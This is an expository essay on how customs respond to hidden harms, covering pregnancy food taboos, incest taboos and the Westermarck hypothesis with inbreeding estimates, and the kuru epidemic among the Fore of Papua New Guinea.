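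Henrich and Henrich's interviews provide some evidence against this. When asked what would happen to the baby, women gave answers as varied as "rough skin" from shark and "smelly joints" from moray eel. Many didn't know, and a few said nothing would happen. The women seem more likely to have learned the rule first and picked up reasons later. Still, most of the answers involved some harm to the child. The women expected neighbours to get angry at anyone who broke a taboo and scold them, and more than half the time said the neighbours would explain that the food could hurt the baby. So girls learn the taboo along with a roughly correct reason, even if the details are wrong.

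The benefit of the taboos would have been hard for anyone to see. According to the study's figures, they prevent one poisoning for about every 50 pregnancies and one for about every 18 children nursed. A village with five births a year would avoid about one poisoning in pregnancy per decade, and only some of those would have injured the child. If women had needed to see healthier babies before adopting the taboos, they would probably never have adopted them. For the same reason, it is hard to see how learners could have identified the women with the best taboos by how well their children were doing.

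On Kei Besar, an island in eastern Indonesia, women rely on a more obvious cue, itching. *Formative research to understand food beliefs and practices relating to pregnancy* reports that nine of 17 people interviewed there thought pregnant women should avoid or limit certain fish, including skipjack and scad, because these tend to make them itch. A traditional birth attendant added that skipjack could upset the baby's stomach. Here too, a food thought to affect the child is also thought to cause a reaction the mother can feel.

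### Taboos on eggs, meat and fruit

Most pregnancy taboos that health researchers write about concern foods with no obvious poison in them. In *Cultural and Traditional Dietary Practices Among African Pregnant Women*, a review from November 2025, 11 of 13 studies reported that women avoided protein-rich foods, most often meat, followed by eggs. *Exploring life cycle and health-related food taboos and their associated reasons*, a 2026 study from Puntland in Somalia, found restrictions in every region on foods including meat, honey, ghee, whole grains and papaya. People there said that honey and ghee cause miscarriage.

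Estimates of how many women follow such taboos vary widely. *Food taboos and associated factors among agro-pastoralist pregnant women* found them among 67.4 per cent of women in one part of eastern Ethiopia, and cites figures of 18.2 per cent in the capital, Addis Ababa, and 77 per cent in Surendranagar, India. Some of this variation comes from differences in method. The timing of restrictions also differs. *Traditional prenatal and postpartum food restrictions among women in northern Lao PDR* (Smith, Tan and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 682 mothers. Only 1.6 per cent had restricted their diet in pregnancy, but 97 per cent had done so after the birth.

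Researchers often assume that these taboos are harmful. Debela, Sisay and colleagues (2023) begin their review, *Food taboo practices and associated factors among pregnant women in Ethiopia*, by stating that taboos keep pregnant women from vital foods, but they set out to measure how common taboos are and which women follow them. The assumption is reasonable where food is scarce. A woman who already eats little protein will probably get too little if she also gives up eggs and meat, and narrow diets can cause diseases such as konzo and pellagra.

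Some food taboos in pregnancy may do neither harm nor good. *Factors associated with dietary diversity among pregnant women* reports that 30 per cent of women in a hill region of Nepal restricted some foods in pregnancy, but their diets did not differ significantly from those of other women. Most had kept to the restrictions only in the first trimester, and some of the forbidden foods, such as jackfruit, were out of season. The women may also have replaced what they gave up with similar foods. An earlier Chinese study likewise found no significant difference in nutrient intake.

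Evidence about birth weight is weaker still. *Maternal associated factors of low birth weight*, a hospital study from Tigray in northern Ethiopia, attributes some of the region's low birth weights to mothers avoiding animal products, but it bases this on interviews about local beliefs. The factors its survey linked to low birth weight were living in the countryside, chronic illness, premature birth and a mother weighing under 50 kilograms. A food taboo could contribute to a mother's low weight, but so could poverty.

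Teaching can change some of these habits. *Effect of nutrition education integrating the health belief model* reports a randomised trial in south-east Ethiopia in which the share of women with food restrictions fell from 12.9 to 6.7 per cent among those who received nutrition education, and barely changed among the others. The women had mostly been avoiding butter, milk and bananas, so this was probably an improvement. A similar campaign on Yasawa would need to preserve the taboo on barracuda, because the fish can be poisonous.

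### Other explanations of pregnancy taboos

Pregnancy sickness does not explain the food taboos on Yasawa well. A community might turn a common disgust into a rule, but the foods that disgusted women there in early pregnancy were not the taboo ones. Women readily explained how they had learned the taboos, yet were baffled when researchers asked how they had learned to be disgusted by a food. Sickness may matter more in places like the Nepalese hills, where most restrictions end after the first trimester.

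Taboos can also serve the people who enforce them. Among the Maasai of northern Tanzania, pregnant women may not eat large meals, and *Food taboos and preferences among adolescent girls, pregnant women, breastfeeding mothers* reports that their husbands and other women usually enforce the rule. The rule gives others control over a woman's diet and could leave more food for the rest of the household. On Yasawa, the taboos on turtle and moray eel leave prized food for other people. But only one woman there said beef was taboo, although it is also prized and pregnant women crave it. This makes it less likely that the taboos are meant to reserve the best food for others.

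A woman may also keep a taboo to signal to her neighbours that she is a careful mother. Yasawan women expected people to be angry at anyone who broke a taboo, which gives them an immediate reason to comply, whatever the food does to the baby. Signalling is a better explanation of why women comply than of which foods are taboo, since giving up any desirable food would send the same message.

In East Africa, the reason women give most often is fear that the baby will grow too big to deliver easily. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* found that 56 per cent of women avoided at least one food, and that nearly half of these gave this reason. *Undernutrition and associated factors among pregnant women attending antenatal care*, published in September 2026, reported that women in Ethiopia's Afar region avoided meat, eggs and milk for the same reason.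 Pregnant Maasai women also limit large meals because of this fear.

The fear of a large baby has some basis where no surgeon is within reach, because a baby that cannot get out may kill its mother. If eating less makes babies smaller, the taboo could save some women's lives. *Antenatal Food Avoidances in Madagascar Suggest an Evolutionary Link Between Subsistence Patterns* proposes a connection of this kind. Farming women there avoided foods for fear of a large baby and a hard delivery, while fishing women tended to avoid animal foods. The study relied on mothers' reports of birth weight, so it cannot establish whether the avoidance works.

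If the taboo does make labour safer, it prevents a visible harm but may cause a hidden one. Everyone in a village remembers a woman who died in labour, but they would find it much harder to connect the eggs a mother did not eat with her baby being born a little too small and dying of an infection eight months later. People who judged the taboo by what they could see would keep it, even if it caused more deaths than it prevented.

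## Incest taboos and the aversion between people raised together

Incest taboos, which forbid sex or marriage between close relatives, may protect children from the effects of having closely related parents, just as food taboos in pregnancy may protect them from something their mothers eat. All known societies have incest taboos, although they differ on which relatives to include. The children of close relatives are more likely than other children to die young or have disabilities, which biologists call inbreeding depression. The harm may appear years after birth, and related parents who lose a four-year-old cannot tell whether the child would have lived if they had been unrelated.

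Many researchers, however, think that people inherit a tendency to lose sexual interest in anyone they grew up with, so custom may not be the main protection against incest. If they are right, genetic evolution produced this protection before the taboo arose, whereas Henrich credits cultural evolution with protecting people from cassava poisoning.

### How much harm inbreeding does

People carry harmful versions of some genes without ill effect because they also have a working copy of each. The child of two relatives may inherit the same harmful version from both parents. The inbreeding coefficient, F, is the probability that a child's two copies of a gene both come from one copy in a shared ancestor.

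The child of a brother and sister has two grandparents, who have four copies of the gene between them. Each copy has a 1/2 chance of reaching the brother and a 1/2 chance of passing from him to the child, and the same chances on the sister's side, so the chance that it reaches the child by both routes is 1/16. There are four copies, so F is 4/16, or 1/4. The child of first cousins is one generation further from the shared ancestors on each side, which halves the chance once per side and gives an F of 1/16.

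A standard formula turns F into S, the share of children who survive:

S = exp(−(A + BF))

A covers the deaths that would happen even if the parents were unrelated, and B measures how steeply survival falls as F rises. Twice B is the number of "lethal equivalents" a person carries, meaning hidden genetic damage that would cause that many deaths, on average, if people inherited it from both parents. *Inbreeding Avoidance Influences the Viability of Reintroduced Populations of African Wild Dogs*, which applies the model to animals, credits it to Morton and colleagues. According to *Characterizing and Eliminating the Inbreeding Load*, their human data came from permissions that the Catholic Church gave relatives to marry in two French departments between 1919 and 1925.

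Dividing the survival of inbred children by that of other children cancels A, so inbreeding reduces survival by a fraction 1 − exp(−BF). *Brother–Sister Marriage in Roman Egypt* (Scheidel 1997) uses a B of 0.7, from Bittles and Neel's review of 38 samples. For the children of first cousins, BF is 0.7 × 1/16, or 0.044, and the loss is 4.3 per cent. For the children of full siblings, BF is 0.175 and the loss is 16.1 per cent. The table also gives the losses for two higher estimates that Scheidel mentions.

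| Lethal equivalents per person | B | Survival lost, first cousins | Survival lost, full siblings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 | 0.7 | 4.3% | 16.1% |
| 2.2 | 1.1 | 6.6% | 24.0% |
| 3.5 | 1.75 | 10.4% | 35.4% |

Cousins' children died more often than others in 36 of the 38 samples. But most of the evidence on human inbreeding comes from cousin marriages, so the 4.3 per cent is closer to a summary of what researchers observed than to a test of the formula. In some small South Indian communities where people have long married relatives, researchers found no significant effect.

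For siblings the formula must be extrapolated beyond most of the data, and a B of 0.7 looks too low for modern Western societies. Studies there found that between a third and a half of the children of incest died or had severe disorders. These figures include disabilities as well as deaths, and the families may have had other problems. Scheidel also suggests a genetic reason for the high rates. Where relatives seldom marry, harmful versions of genes rarely meet in one child, so selection removes few of them and the population carries more.

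The harm is harder to notice where many children die anyway. Scheidel estimates that 52.6 per cent of children in Roman Egypt died before the age of ten. With a B of 0.7, this rises to 54.6 per cent for the children of first cousins and 60.2 per cent for those of full siblings. In a family with six births, that means an average of 3.2 deaths if the parents are unrelated, 3.3 if they are cousins and 3.6 if they are siblings. No couple could have seen such a difference by comparing their family with their neighbours'. In a population where only 5 per cent of children die, the same formula gives 20 per cent for the children of siblings, which people would notice much sooner. Visible birth defects might have been a better clue than deaths.

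### Rival explanations of the taboo

Edward Westermarck, a Finnish anthropologist, argued in 1891 that people who live closely together from early childhood develop an aversion to sex with each other. He thought natural selection had favoured the aversion because it kept people from having children with relatives. He also argued that societies forbid incest because most of their members find it repellent. Shor and Simchai (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, stress that the aversion could be real even if the taboo did not come from it.

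Sigmund Freud held almost the opposite view. He thought that people's first sexual wishes are for family members, that the taboo exists to suppress these wishes, and that the disgust people express helps to hide them. The anthropologist James Frazer had objected to Westermarck that nobody needs a law against something nobody wants to do, which fits Freud's theory.

But the aversion, though common, is not universal. *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest*, a 2024 study, notes that siblings are more common perpetrators of sexual abuse within families than fathers or stepfathers. Bevc and Silverman's 1993 survey of university students (abstract reproduced on PsychTable) suggests why the aversion sometimes fails. Among students who reported sexual contact with a sibling, those who had attempted or had intercourse were more likely to have lived apart from that sibling for over a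 year before age six. Westermarck would have predicted this, although a long separation can also be a sign of a troubled home.

Edward Tylor and, later, Claude Lévi-Strauss explained the taboo by the allies a family gains when it marries its children into other families instead of to each other. This explanation accounts better for rules about marriage than for rules about sex. Critics also object that the alliances may be a result of the taboo and not its cause. Bronislaw Malinowski and Talcott Parsons, among others, thought that incest would disrupt the family.

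A taboo could also have started for any of these reasons and then spread through cultural evolution, because the families or groups that kept it raised more children. It could have spread this way only if it changed what people did.

### Taiwanese brides who grew up with their husbands

Until the mid-twentieth century, many Chinese families acquired a daughter-in-law by adopting a small girl and raising her with their son. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf called this a "minor" marriage, as opposed to a "major" marriage, in which the couple usually first met on their wedding day. When Wolf began fieldwork in northern Taiwan in the late 1950s, nearly half the women over thirty had entered minor marriages. Their families wanted the marriages to produce children, so any aversion had to overcome strong social pressure.

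In *Reformulating (Yet Again) the Incest Avoidance Problem*, Wolf reconstructs more than 20,000 marriages from household registers that Japanese colonial police began in 1905. He found that women who joined their husband's family at an early age had 40 per cent lower fertility than women in major marriages and were three times as likely to divorce. He also asked relatives and neighbours whether 551 women had had affairs. By their account, women who had married a childhood companion were more than twice as likely to have had an affair.

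The effect was strongest for girls who arrived as babies. The table shows births per 1,000 years of marriage for women born between 1890 and 1920 who were in minor marriages. The last column gives Wolf's index, which subtracts five births for every divorce to reflect both signs of an unhappy match, few births and divorce.

| Girl's age when she met her future husband | Births per 1,000 years of marriage | Index including divorce |
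| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 | 185 | 122 |
| 3 | 229 | 167 |
| 6 | 235 | 194 |
| 9 | 266 | 248 |
| 12 | 274 | 251 |

Shor's *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* (2015) collects other explanations for why these marriages went badly. Families often treated adopted girls harshly, and neighbours looked down on minor marriages. According to one critic, the children grew up as brother and sister and learned only around the time of the wedding that they were not, so the ordinary incest taboo could have put them off each other. Shor and Simchai add that couples in minor marriages still had more than four children on average, which suggests reduced attraction rather than outright aversion.

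Harsh treatment does not easily explain one of Wolf's results. About 5 per cent of the girls joined the family before their future husband was born, and fertility in these marriages was low whatever the girl's age on arrival. It averaged 193 births per 1,000 years for girls who arrived before the age of five, close to the 180 in marriages where the girl arrived as a baby and the boy was under five. If mistreatment were the cause, a girl who arrived at four should have been affected about equally whether or not the boy had been born. Fertility seems to depend instead on how old the younger of the two was when they met. The numbers are small, however, and a wife several years older than her husband might have fewer children for other reasons.

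Wolf does not know what causes the effect. One of his colleagues suggested that it comes from being nursed by the same woman, since mothers-in-law often breastfed the girls they adopted as babies. Wolf himself proposes that small children become attached to an older companion as they would to a parent, and that this bond prevents sexual interest later.

Justine McCabe found a similar pattern in a Lebanese village where men often married their father's brother's daughter, whom they had usually known from childhood. These marriages produced 23 per cent fewer children than others and ended in divorce four times as often.

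### What happened in the kibbutzim

On Israel's collective farms, the kibbutzim, children once lived from birth in communal houses with others of the same age and saw their parents for a few hours a day. Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages among people from 211 kibbutzim. Only 14 of the couples came from the same peer group, and none of those 14 had spent all of their first six years together. Shepher took this as strong support for Westermarck, because he believed parents would have welcomed such marriages.

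The low number has more ordinary explanations. Most young people did military service before marrying and met many others there. Peers were the same age, and women who grew up in the system often said that the boys in their group seemed immature. Hartung reanalyzed the data in 1985 and concluded that the marriage rate was close to what one would expect given the other partners available. Several earlier researchers had also reported that adults disapproved of romance within the group, contrary to what Shepher believed.

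Shor and Simchai interviewed 60 people who had grown up in this system. A third reported strong sexual attraction to at least one peer, another fifth reported moderate attraction, and 43 per cent reported indifference. Only two described anything like aversion. Even so, only three had had consensual intercourse with someone from their group. Half of the 60 gave not wanting to damage the group as a reason for feeling no attraction or for not acting on the attraction they felt, and people from close-knit groups reported less attraction.

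These results are evidence against a blanket aversion, but not against a weaker effect. The interviewees had about six peers of the opposite sex on average, and were counted as attracted if they reported attraction to any one of them. If each interviewee had an independent 11 per cent chance of being attracted to each peer, about half would still have reported attraction to at least one. The study had no comparable figure for young people the interviewees had not grown up with, so it cannot show whether 11 per cent is low.

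Maryanski, Sanderson and Russell (2012) objected that many of the younger interviewees had not had a traditional kibbutz childhood, because by the 1970s children in many places were sleeping at home. Shor and Simchai (2012) replied that everyone in the sample had lived in the full communal system until at least age six.

In the same year, Lieberman and Lobel published surveys of 49 people who had grown up in kibbutzim. Men who had lived with a female peer for longer were less attracted to her, as Westermarck would predict, but the relationship was reversed for women. The kibbutzim are therefore weaker evidence for the aversion than they first appeared, and weaker than the Taiwanese registers.

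### Living together as a sign of kinship

People cannot perceive genetic relatedness directly, so an inherited aversion to incest would have to rely on some cue. In *Does morality have a biological basis?*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2003) tested whether the time two children spend living in the same home is such a cue. The longer people had lived with an opposite-sex sibling, the more strongly they objected to incest between siblings, even when the sibling was not genetically related to them. When the researchers controlled for time lived together, people's beliefs about whether they were related made no difference to how strongly they objected.

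Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, proposed that the mind combines two cues into an estimate of kinship. An older child can see its mother caring for a newborn, a reliable sign that the baby is a sibling. A younger child never sees this with its older siblings, so it has to rely on years of living together. They proposed that the same estimate also affects how much people help their siblings.

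Attempts to extend this work have had mixed results. *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* (Luo, 2011) analysed the reactions of 322 Chinese students to a story about incest. Each had exactly one sibling, of the opposite sex. Among men without the newborn cue, mostly younger brothers, those within three years of their sister's age were more averse, scoring 9.85 on a scale from 2 to 14, compared with 7.15 for those with a larger age gap. The gap made no significant difference for older brothers or women. In *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* (2016), years of living with an opposite-sex sibling did not have the expected effect, though years with a same-sex sibling did.

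These surveys ask people from societies with strong taboos about acts that nearly all of them condemn, so they can detect only differences in degree. A 2021 meta-analysis of 88 species found that animals rarely avoid inbreeding, although avoidance was more common in species whose young grow up together. The harm from inbreeding therefore does not guarantee that natural selection produced an aversion to it. For humans, the best evidence is still the Taiwanese marriages, where couples acted against their families' wishes.

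### Brothers and sisters who married in Roman Egypt

Sibling marriage apparently became popular in Egypt under Roman rule, which should not happen if people everywhere inherit an aversion to those they grew up with. Strong (2005) notes that people announced these marriages openly in wedding invitations and wills. Roman officials took a census every 14 years, and Scheidel analysed the surviving returns from one district west of modern Cairo. Of 102 marriages, 20 were between full siblings and four between half-siblings. All 24 come from the second century CE, when they made up 30 per cent of the recorded marriages.

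Only about 40 per cent of couples would have had both a son and a daughter who lived long enough to marry, and only about 20 per cent would have had them in the preferred order, with the son older. Many of the families who could marry their son to their daughter must therefore have done so.

Historians disagree about whether the couples were siblings by birth. Huebner (2010), in *‘Brother-Sister’ Marriage in Roman Egypt*, argues that one spouse was adopted, a family strategy with parallels elsewhere. Remijsen and Clarysse (2010), in *Incest or Adoption?*, reply that neither household sizes nor family members' names fit this explanation, and that ancient authors thought Egyptians really married their sisters. Scheidel points out that some returns describe a wife as her husband's sister "of the same father and the same mother". Adoption can't easily explain this wording, so the traditional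 view that the couples were siblings by birth seems more likely.

Either way, the marriages are hard to reconcile with Westermarck's hypothesis. Whether the husbands were adopted young or were their wives' brothers by birth, the couples would have grown up together and should have had fewer children, as the couples in Taiwan did. Yet the census shows no sign of low fertility among them, and some of the largest families on record had sibling parents. With so few couples, a moderate drop could go undetected. Huebner's version would also be consistent with the hypothesis if the adopted sons-in-law were already adults.

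If the couples were siblings by birth, inbreeding presumably harmed their children. Scheidel calculates that a woman who lived through her childbearing years needed six births on average to keep the population steady, but 7.2 if she had married her brother and 8.9 if her family had married this way for three generations in a row. He found no ancient source that mentions any harm to the children. The third-century census returns record 19 marriages, none between siblings, and Scheidel can only speculate that accumulated deaths contributed to their absence. Historians who think the couples were real siblings attribute the custom's rise partly to an earlier law that allowed it and to the growing importance of private property, which a marriage between heirs would have kept together.

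### Whether the taboo adds anything to the aversion

Cofnas (2020), in *Are moral norms rooted in instincts?*, argues that even a real aversion would not explain the taboo. The aversion is to people one grew up with, but the taboo also covers siblings who were raised apart. A personal aversion also doesn't explain why people forbid others to do the same thing. Most people, for example, don't want to eat chalk but don't forbid others to eat it.

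Neven Sesardic answers the first point by suggesting that people explain the feeling to themselves with the most natural category, "my sister" rather than "someone I spent my early childhood with". Cofnas replies that "sister" may be a meaningful category only because societies already have special rules about sisters. On the second point, Lieberman and colleagues found in 2003 that people who had lived longer with a sibling condemned other people's incest more strongly. This makes it plausible that the aversion helps sustain the taboo. It is weaker evidence about how the taboo began, because everyone in the study had grown up in a society that already had one.

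Cofnas thinks a taboo based on recognising the dangers of inbreeding would avoid both problems, since the danger comes from being related and gives people a reason to care what others do. Even the biologist E. O. Wilson, who thought most taboos grew out of the aversion, accepted that some societies might have noticed the harm to children. Because the differences in mortality are small, they would have had to learn of it mainly from striking birth defects. People can also easily pick up the belief without evidence. One woman told Shor and Simchai that sex with a classmate felt as if it would lead to disabled children, although she and her classmates were unrelated.

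The kibbutzim offer some evidence that the taboo protects people where the aversion would not. Children there spent far more time with their peers than with their brothers and sisters, who lived in other houses. But Lieberman and Lobel's participants judged sex between siblings much more harshly than sex between classmates, rating them 3.8 and 8.9 on a scale from 1 (most wrong) to 10 (least wrong). Shor attributes the difference to the incest taboo, but concedes that a trace of the shared mother, such as her smell, might also have served as a cue to kinship.

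Rules about cousins fit the biology less well. Many societies forbid marriage between the children of two brothers or two sisters but encourage it between the children of a brother and a sister. Both kinds of cousin share the same proportion of genes, and F is 1/16 for the children of either kind of marriage. In the Lebanese village, men favoured their father's brother's daughter, a match that many other societies forbid. Some societies forbid marriage within a clan even between people with no traceable relationship, while allowing relatives from different clans to marry. Alliance explains such rules better than inbreeding does. Where clan membership passes through the father, for example, a man's father's brother's daughter belongs to his clan, so marrying her brings in no new allies.

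Siblings probably avoid incest in large part because people inherit a tendency to lose sexual interest in those they grew up with, and taboos probably reinforce this aversion and extend it to relatives who grew up separately. If this is right, people don't need to understand genetics or keep track of which children died. Their feelings towards those they grew up with are the immediate cue, as bitterness is for cassava, and genetic selection had far longer to develop that cue than any custom did. Egypt is the main reason for doubt, because it suggests that custom can overcome the aversion, if it exists.

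The aversion gives no protection against marrying a cousin who grew up in another household. Many societies encourage cousin marriage, which suggests that cultural evolution alone cannot reliably detect a 4 per cent loss of children. But these marriages may bring enough property, allies or extra births to make up for the loss, and in some populations related couples do have more children than average. Families can see most of those advantages within a few years of the wedding, whereas the extra deaths are hard to pick out among so many others.

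## Kuru among the Fore: a slow disease that custom did not stop

Kuru is a fatal brain disease that spread in the twentieth century among the Fore, farmers in the Eastern Highlands of Papua New Guinea, and among neighbouring peoples who intermarried with them. Nobody in the affected villages could overlook it, whereas cousin marriage adds too few child deaths for most families to notice. People caught kuru by eating the bodies of dead relatives at funerals. The South Fore, who suffered most, continued this custom until colonial officials and missionaries made them stop. Several neighbouring peoples seem to have protected themselves earlier by refusing to eat anyone who had died of kuru.

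Kuru begins with headaches and aching joints. Patients then become unsteady and start to tremble, lose the ability to walk and later to sit up, and die after about a year on average. The cause is a prion, a misfolded form of a protein found in everyone's brain, which makes normal copies of the protein misfold too. A similar illness, Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (CJD), arises by chance in one or two people per million each year worldwide. *The epidemiology of kuru* (Alpers, 2008) describes the accepted explanation of how kuru began. One person developed a disease of this kind, relatives ate the body and became infected, and others later ate their bodies. Many communities outside the region also ate their dead and came to no harm.

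### Who ate what at funerals

Researchers who work with the Fore call the custom "transumption" because they consider "cannibalism" derogatory. The Fore thought it was better for a body to be eaten by people who loved the dead person than by worms or maggots. Whitfield, Pako and colleagues (2008), in *Mortuary rites of the South Fore and kuru*, explain that eating the body was also meant to protect the living. The Fore believed that decaying flesh gave off a pollution, the *kwela*, that could harm the family. They believed that if female relatives by marriage ate the body, their wombs would contain the *kwela* until a later ritual sent it away.

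The women took precautions against this danger. They kept babies three or four metres from the body, fed visiting mourners from the end of a sharpened stick so that they did not touch the meat, and burned the utensils. They cooked the flesh with ferns in bamboo tubes and crushed the bones to eat them too. According to *Understanding kuru* (Lindenbaum, 2008), they left only the gall bladder, because it was too bitter. The brain, which carried most of the infection, was a delicacy. The Fore had no warning of kuru from taste, while cassava eaters get some warning of cyanide.

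Men in the south rarely ate human flesh and never ate the brain. Boys ate with their mothers until they moved into the men's house at about six to eight, while girls kept taking part all their lives. This explains why, between 1957 and 1959, 60 per cent of patients were women, only 2 per cent were men, and the rest were children and adolescents of both sexes.

Children were not supposed to eat brain, because people thought it would stunt their growth. Some South Fore communities enforced the rule, but in others mothers gave in when children asked for some, and a few people thought brain was good for growth. The taboo protected children from kuru, which it was not meant to prevent, but only where adults enforced it.

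### When the custom and the disease began

Lindenbaum and her fellow anthropologist Robert Glasse lived with the South Fore from 1961 to 1963. They estimated from what people told them that the South Fore had adopted the custom from groups to the north in about 1890 or 1900. Jerome Whitfield, who worked there later, found evidence that it went back six generations. Counting back from his fieldwork at 25 years to a generation would put that around the middle of the nineteenth century.

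The history of the disease is less disputed. *Kuru, the First Human Prion Disease* (Liberski, Gajos and colleagues, 2019) places the first cases in about 1900 in Uwami, a village of the neighbouring Keiagana people. Kuru reached the North Fore around 1920 and the centre of South Fore territory by 1930, but it did not reach some villages further south until the 1940s. People could name the early victims, and the genealogies that Lindenbaum and Glasse collected showed hardly any kuru deaths in the oldest generation.

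The region had about 40,000 people in the 1950s. At the worldwide rate of CJD, a population that size would have one case every 12 to 25 years. The real interval was probably longer, since CJD mostly affects older people and few there lived past 50. Even so, the longer the custom had existed, the luckier people must have been to avoid an epidemic before 1900. On either dating, most South Fore villages had eaten their dead for at least 20 years before kuru arrived, so the custom seemed safe from their own experience.

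### An epidemic that killed women

About 2,500 people died of kuru between 1957 and 1977. In some villages it killed as many as 35 of every 1,000 people in a year. By 1962 the South Fore had 1.64 males for every female. Of 125 adult men in the village of Wanitabe, 63 had no living wife and another ten had never married. Widowers took over planting, weeding and sometimes cooking. Families began to withhold bride price, the payment for a wife, until she had lived long enough to have a child.

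People were therefore well aware of the harm and could adjust to its consequences. But women still moved to their husbands' villages when they married, even where kuru was common. *Population structure and migration in the Eastern Highlands of Papua New Guinea* (Quinn, Whitfield and colleagues, 2024) reports genetic evidence of this in an excess of women among migrants to the worst-affected areas.

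### Why the cause was hard to see

The time between infection and illness varied widely. In *A clinical study of kuru patients with long incubation periods*, Collinge, Whitfield and colleagues (2008) studied the last 11 patients they could find between 1996 and 2004. They assumed that none of the seven men had become infected after the age of seven, which gave estimated minimum delays of 39 to 56 years. The longest was for a man born in 1933, who turned seven in 1940 and fell ill in 1996. Some children fell ill at four or five, and Alpers thinks the delay may often have been as short as two years. The average delay was about 12 years.

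A woman who fell ill with kuru had usually been to many funerals, and most of the early ones were for people who had died of something else. Some of those who ate with her at these funerals might have died ten years before her, while others stayed healthy into old age. Even if she had suspected that a funeral meal had made her ill, she could not have worked out which one.

Women and small children ate the dead and died of kuru, while men did neither. This was the one conspicuous clue, and someone who copied the habits of the healthy would have copied the men and been safe. But Fore men and women differed in many other ways, including where they slept and what work they did, and the Fore explained the pattern differently. They believed that men were killing women by sorcery.

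The Fore refused to eat people who had died of dysentery or leprosy, and possibly yaws, but looked favourably on eating victims of kuru. Dysentery spreads within days, so people could have learned from experience to avoid those bodies. Leprosy takes years to appear, so quick feedback can't explain that rule, but the visible sores may have put people off. Kuru damages the brain and leaves no sores. If this explains the difference, the Fore's rules protected them from infections with an immediate cue but not from kuru, which had none.

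### Sorcery, divination and a proposed experiment

When kuru first appeared, the Fore joked with the sick women, who laughed uncontrollably, and treated them as temporarily deranged. They also fed the women bark from the casuarina tree, whose swaying fronds resembled their trembling. The Fore concluded that sorcerers were responsible only after it became clear that every patient died.

The Fore thought a sorcerer stole something from his victim, such as hair or a scrap of food, wrapped it in leaves and put it in swampy ground. They believed the victim began to tremble as the bundle rotted. Unlike the idea of temporary madness, this theory could explain why healthy young women died and why no remedy worked. People who believed it also knew what to do, which was to find the sorcerer and make him stop.

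*Kuru* (Liberski, 2013) describes several ways of looking for the sorcerer. In one, a relative put the victim's hair in one bamboo tube and a freshly killed possum in another, called out a suspect's name and put the possum in the fire. If its liver stayed raw, the suspect was judged guilty. The procedure could only choose among sorcerers, so no result would have counted against the belief in sorcery itself. If relatives could not bribe or frighten the suspect into releasing the victim, they might kill the suspect.

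Families also travelled a long way for treatment. Between April and August 1961, more than 70 patients visited a healer among the neighbouring Gimi, who bled them, gave them medicinal bark and leaves, and told them where the sorcerer might be. None of this could have cured them, but kuru took about a year to kill, so a family might have returned home hopeful.

From November 1962 to March 1963, one South Fore community after another held public meetings about the epidemic. Speakers debated whether kuru was sorcery or a "sickness", which to them meant an illness that no man had caused on purpose. They knew that government officers and medical researchers thought it was a sickness. Some leaders proposed asking the government to take all the men to a remote place, leave the women and children behind, and see whether kuru stopped.

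This was a sensible experiment, and a more demanding one than the possum test, because it could have shown that the men were innocent. But the delay would have made the result hard to interpret. Women would have kept dying in the first few years, which would have been evidence against sorcery. The South Fore had already stopped eating their dead, though, and deaths from kuru had fallen by 23 per cent between 1957–59 and 1961–63. If the men had stayed away for ten years, kuru would have become much rarer, and their absence would have seemed to be the cause. The South Fore never carried out the plan. By February 1963 new cases had appeared despite promises to end sorcery, and people were having doubts about sending the men away.

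### Neighbours who refused to eat the victims

*Cultural factors that affected the spatial and temporal epidemiology of kuru* (Whitfield, Pako and colleagues, 2017) draws on interviews with 185 people who had taken part in these funerals or seen them, mostly as children. According to these accounts, six neighbouring groups, including the Keiagana, ate kuru victims at first but soon decided that the disease was contagious and stopped. A seventh group, the Awa, had never eaten them. Most of the North Fore later also decided that kuru was contagious, but the South Fore did not.

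Kuru's spread may have suggested contagion. The first victims in a village were often wives who had come from a village that already had kuru, and an observant person could have noticed that it seemed to travel with them. Kuru does not spread through ordinary contact, so these groups were wrong about the details. But they already had the idea that some bodies carry disease, and once they applied it to kuru, they avoided the one kind of contact that did spread it.

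These are childhood memories, and the interviews took place between 1996 and 2010, long after scientists had found the cause. Hindsight may have made earlier decisions seem clearer than they were. The pattern of deaths gives the accounts some support. The last death from kuru north of a line across the middle of the region was in 1985, and the last death south of it was in 2009. Officials had ended the custom in the north only a few years earlier than in the south, which hardly explains a gap of 24 years.

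But a place with fewer infected people would be less likely to have someone who fell ill exceptionally long after infection, and the north had fewer infected people for more than one reason. Most of the neighbouring groups let only older women eat the brain and internal organs, and kept children away from these tissues. Several of these groups had no cases in children under 12. So the figures show that the north was less exposed, but not how much of the difference came from a decision about kuru.

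Whitfield and colleagues also found that villages near a language boundary often followed the funeral customs of the people on the other side. Some Gimi, Keiagana and North Fore villages close to the South Fore ate kuru victims, as the South Fore did. The dangerous custom had spread at these boundaries, or at least persisted, whereas we would expect the safer one to have spread south if communities reliably copied healthier neighbours.

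### How the epidemic ended before anyone understood it

Australian patrols reached the northernmost affected villages in 1947, and the government opened a post at Okapa, in Fore territory, in 1954. Officials and missionaries regarded eating the dead as an offence and a perversion. Under pressure from the police, people soon stopped doing it in public, although some South Fore families continued in secret for several years. By 1960 it had practically ended. Lindenbaum writes that officials, missionaries and the Fore all saw no connection between the practice and kuru.

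The ban's benefit appeared first among the youngest. Between 1957–59 and 1961–63, deaths among children fell by 57 per cent, much more than deaths overall. Nobody born after 1959 is known to have had the disease. By 1974 no one under 20 was dying of it, but older people continued to die for another 35 years. A villager who judged the ban by whether her sisters and aunts survived would have thought for many years that it had made no difference.

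Medical researchers also had the cause wrong. One early diagnosis was hysteria. After systematic research began in 1957, many favoured the theory that kuru was inherited, since it ran in families and patients had no fever or other sign of infection. In 1961 the geneticist Henry Bennett sent Lindenbaum and Glasse to record family trees that would support this theory. They found that many victims in the same "family" were relatives by adoption or formal agreement and shared no close ancestor. They also found that kuru had arrived within living memory, whereas an inherited disease so common and deadly should have been ancient or already dying out. They suggested that people caught it by eating the dead, but most medical researchers paid little attention.

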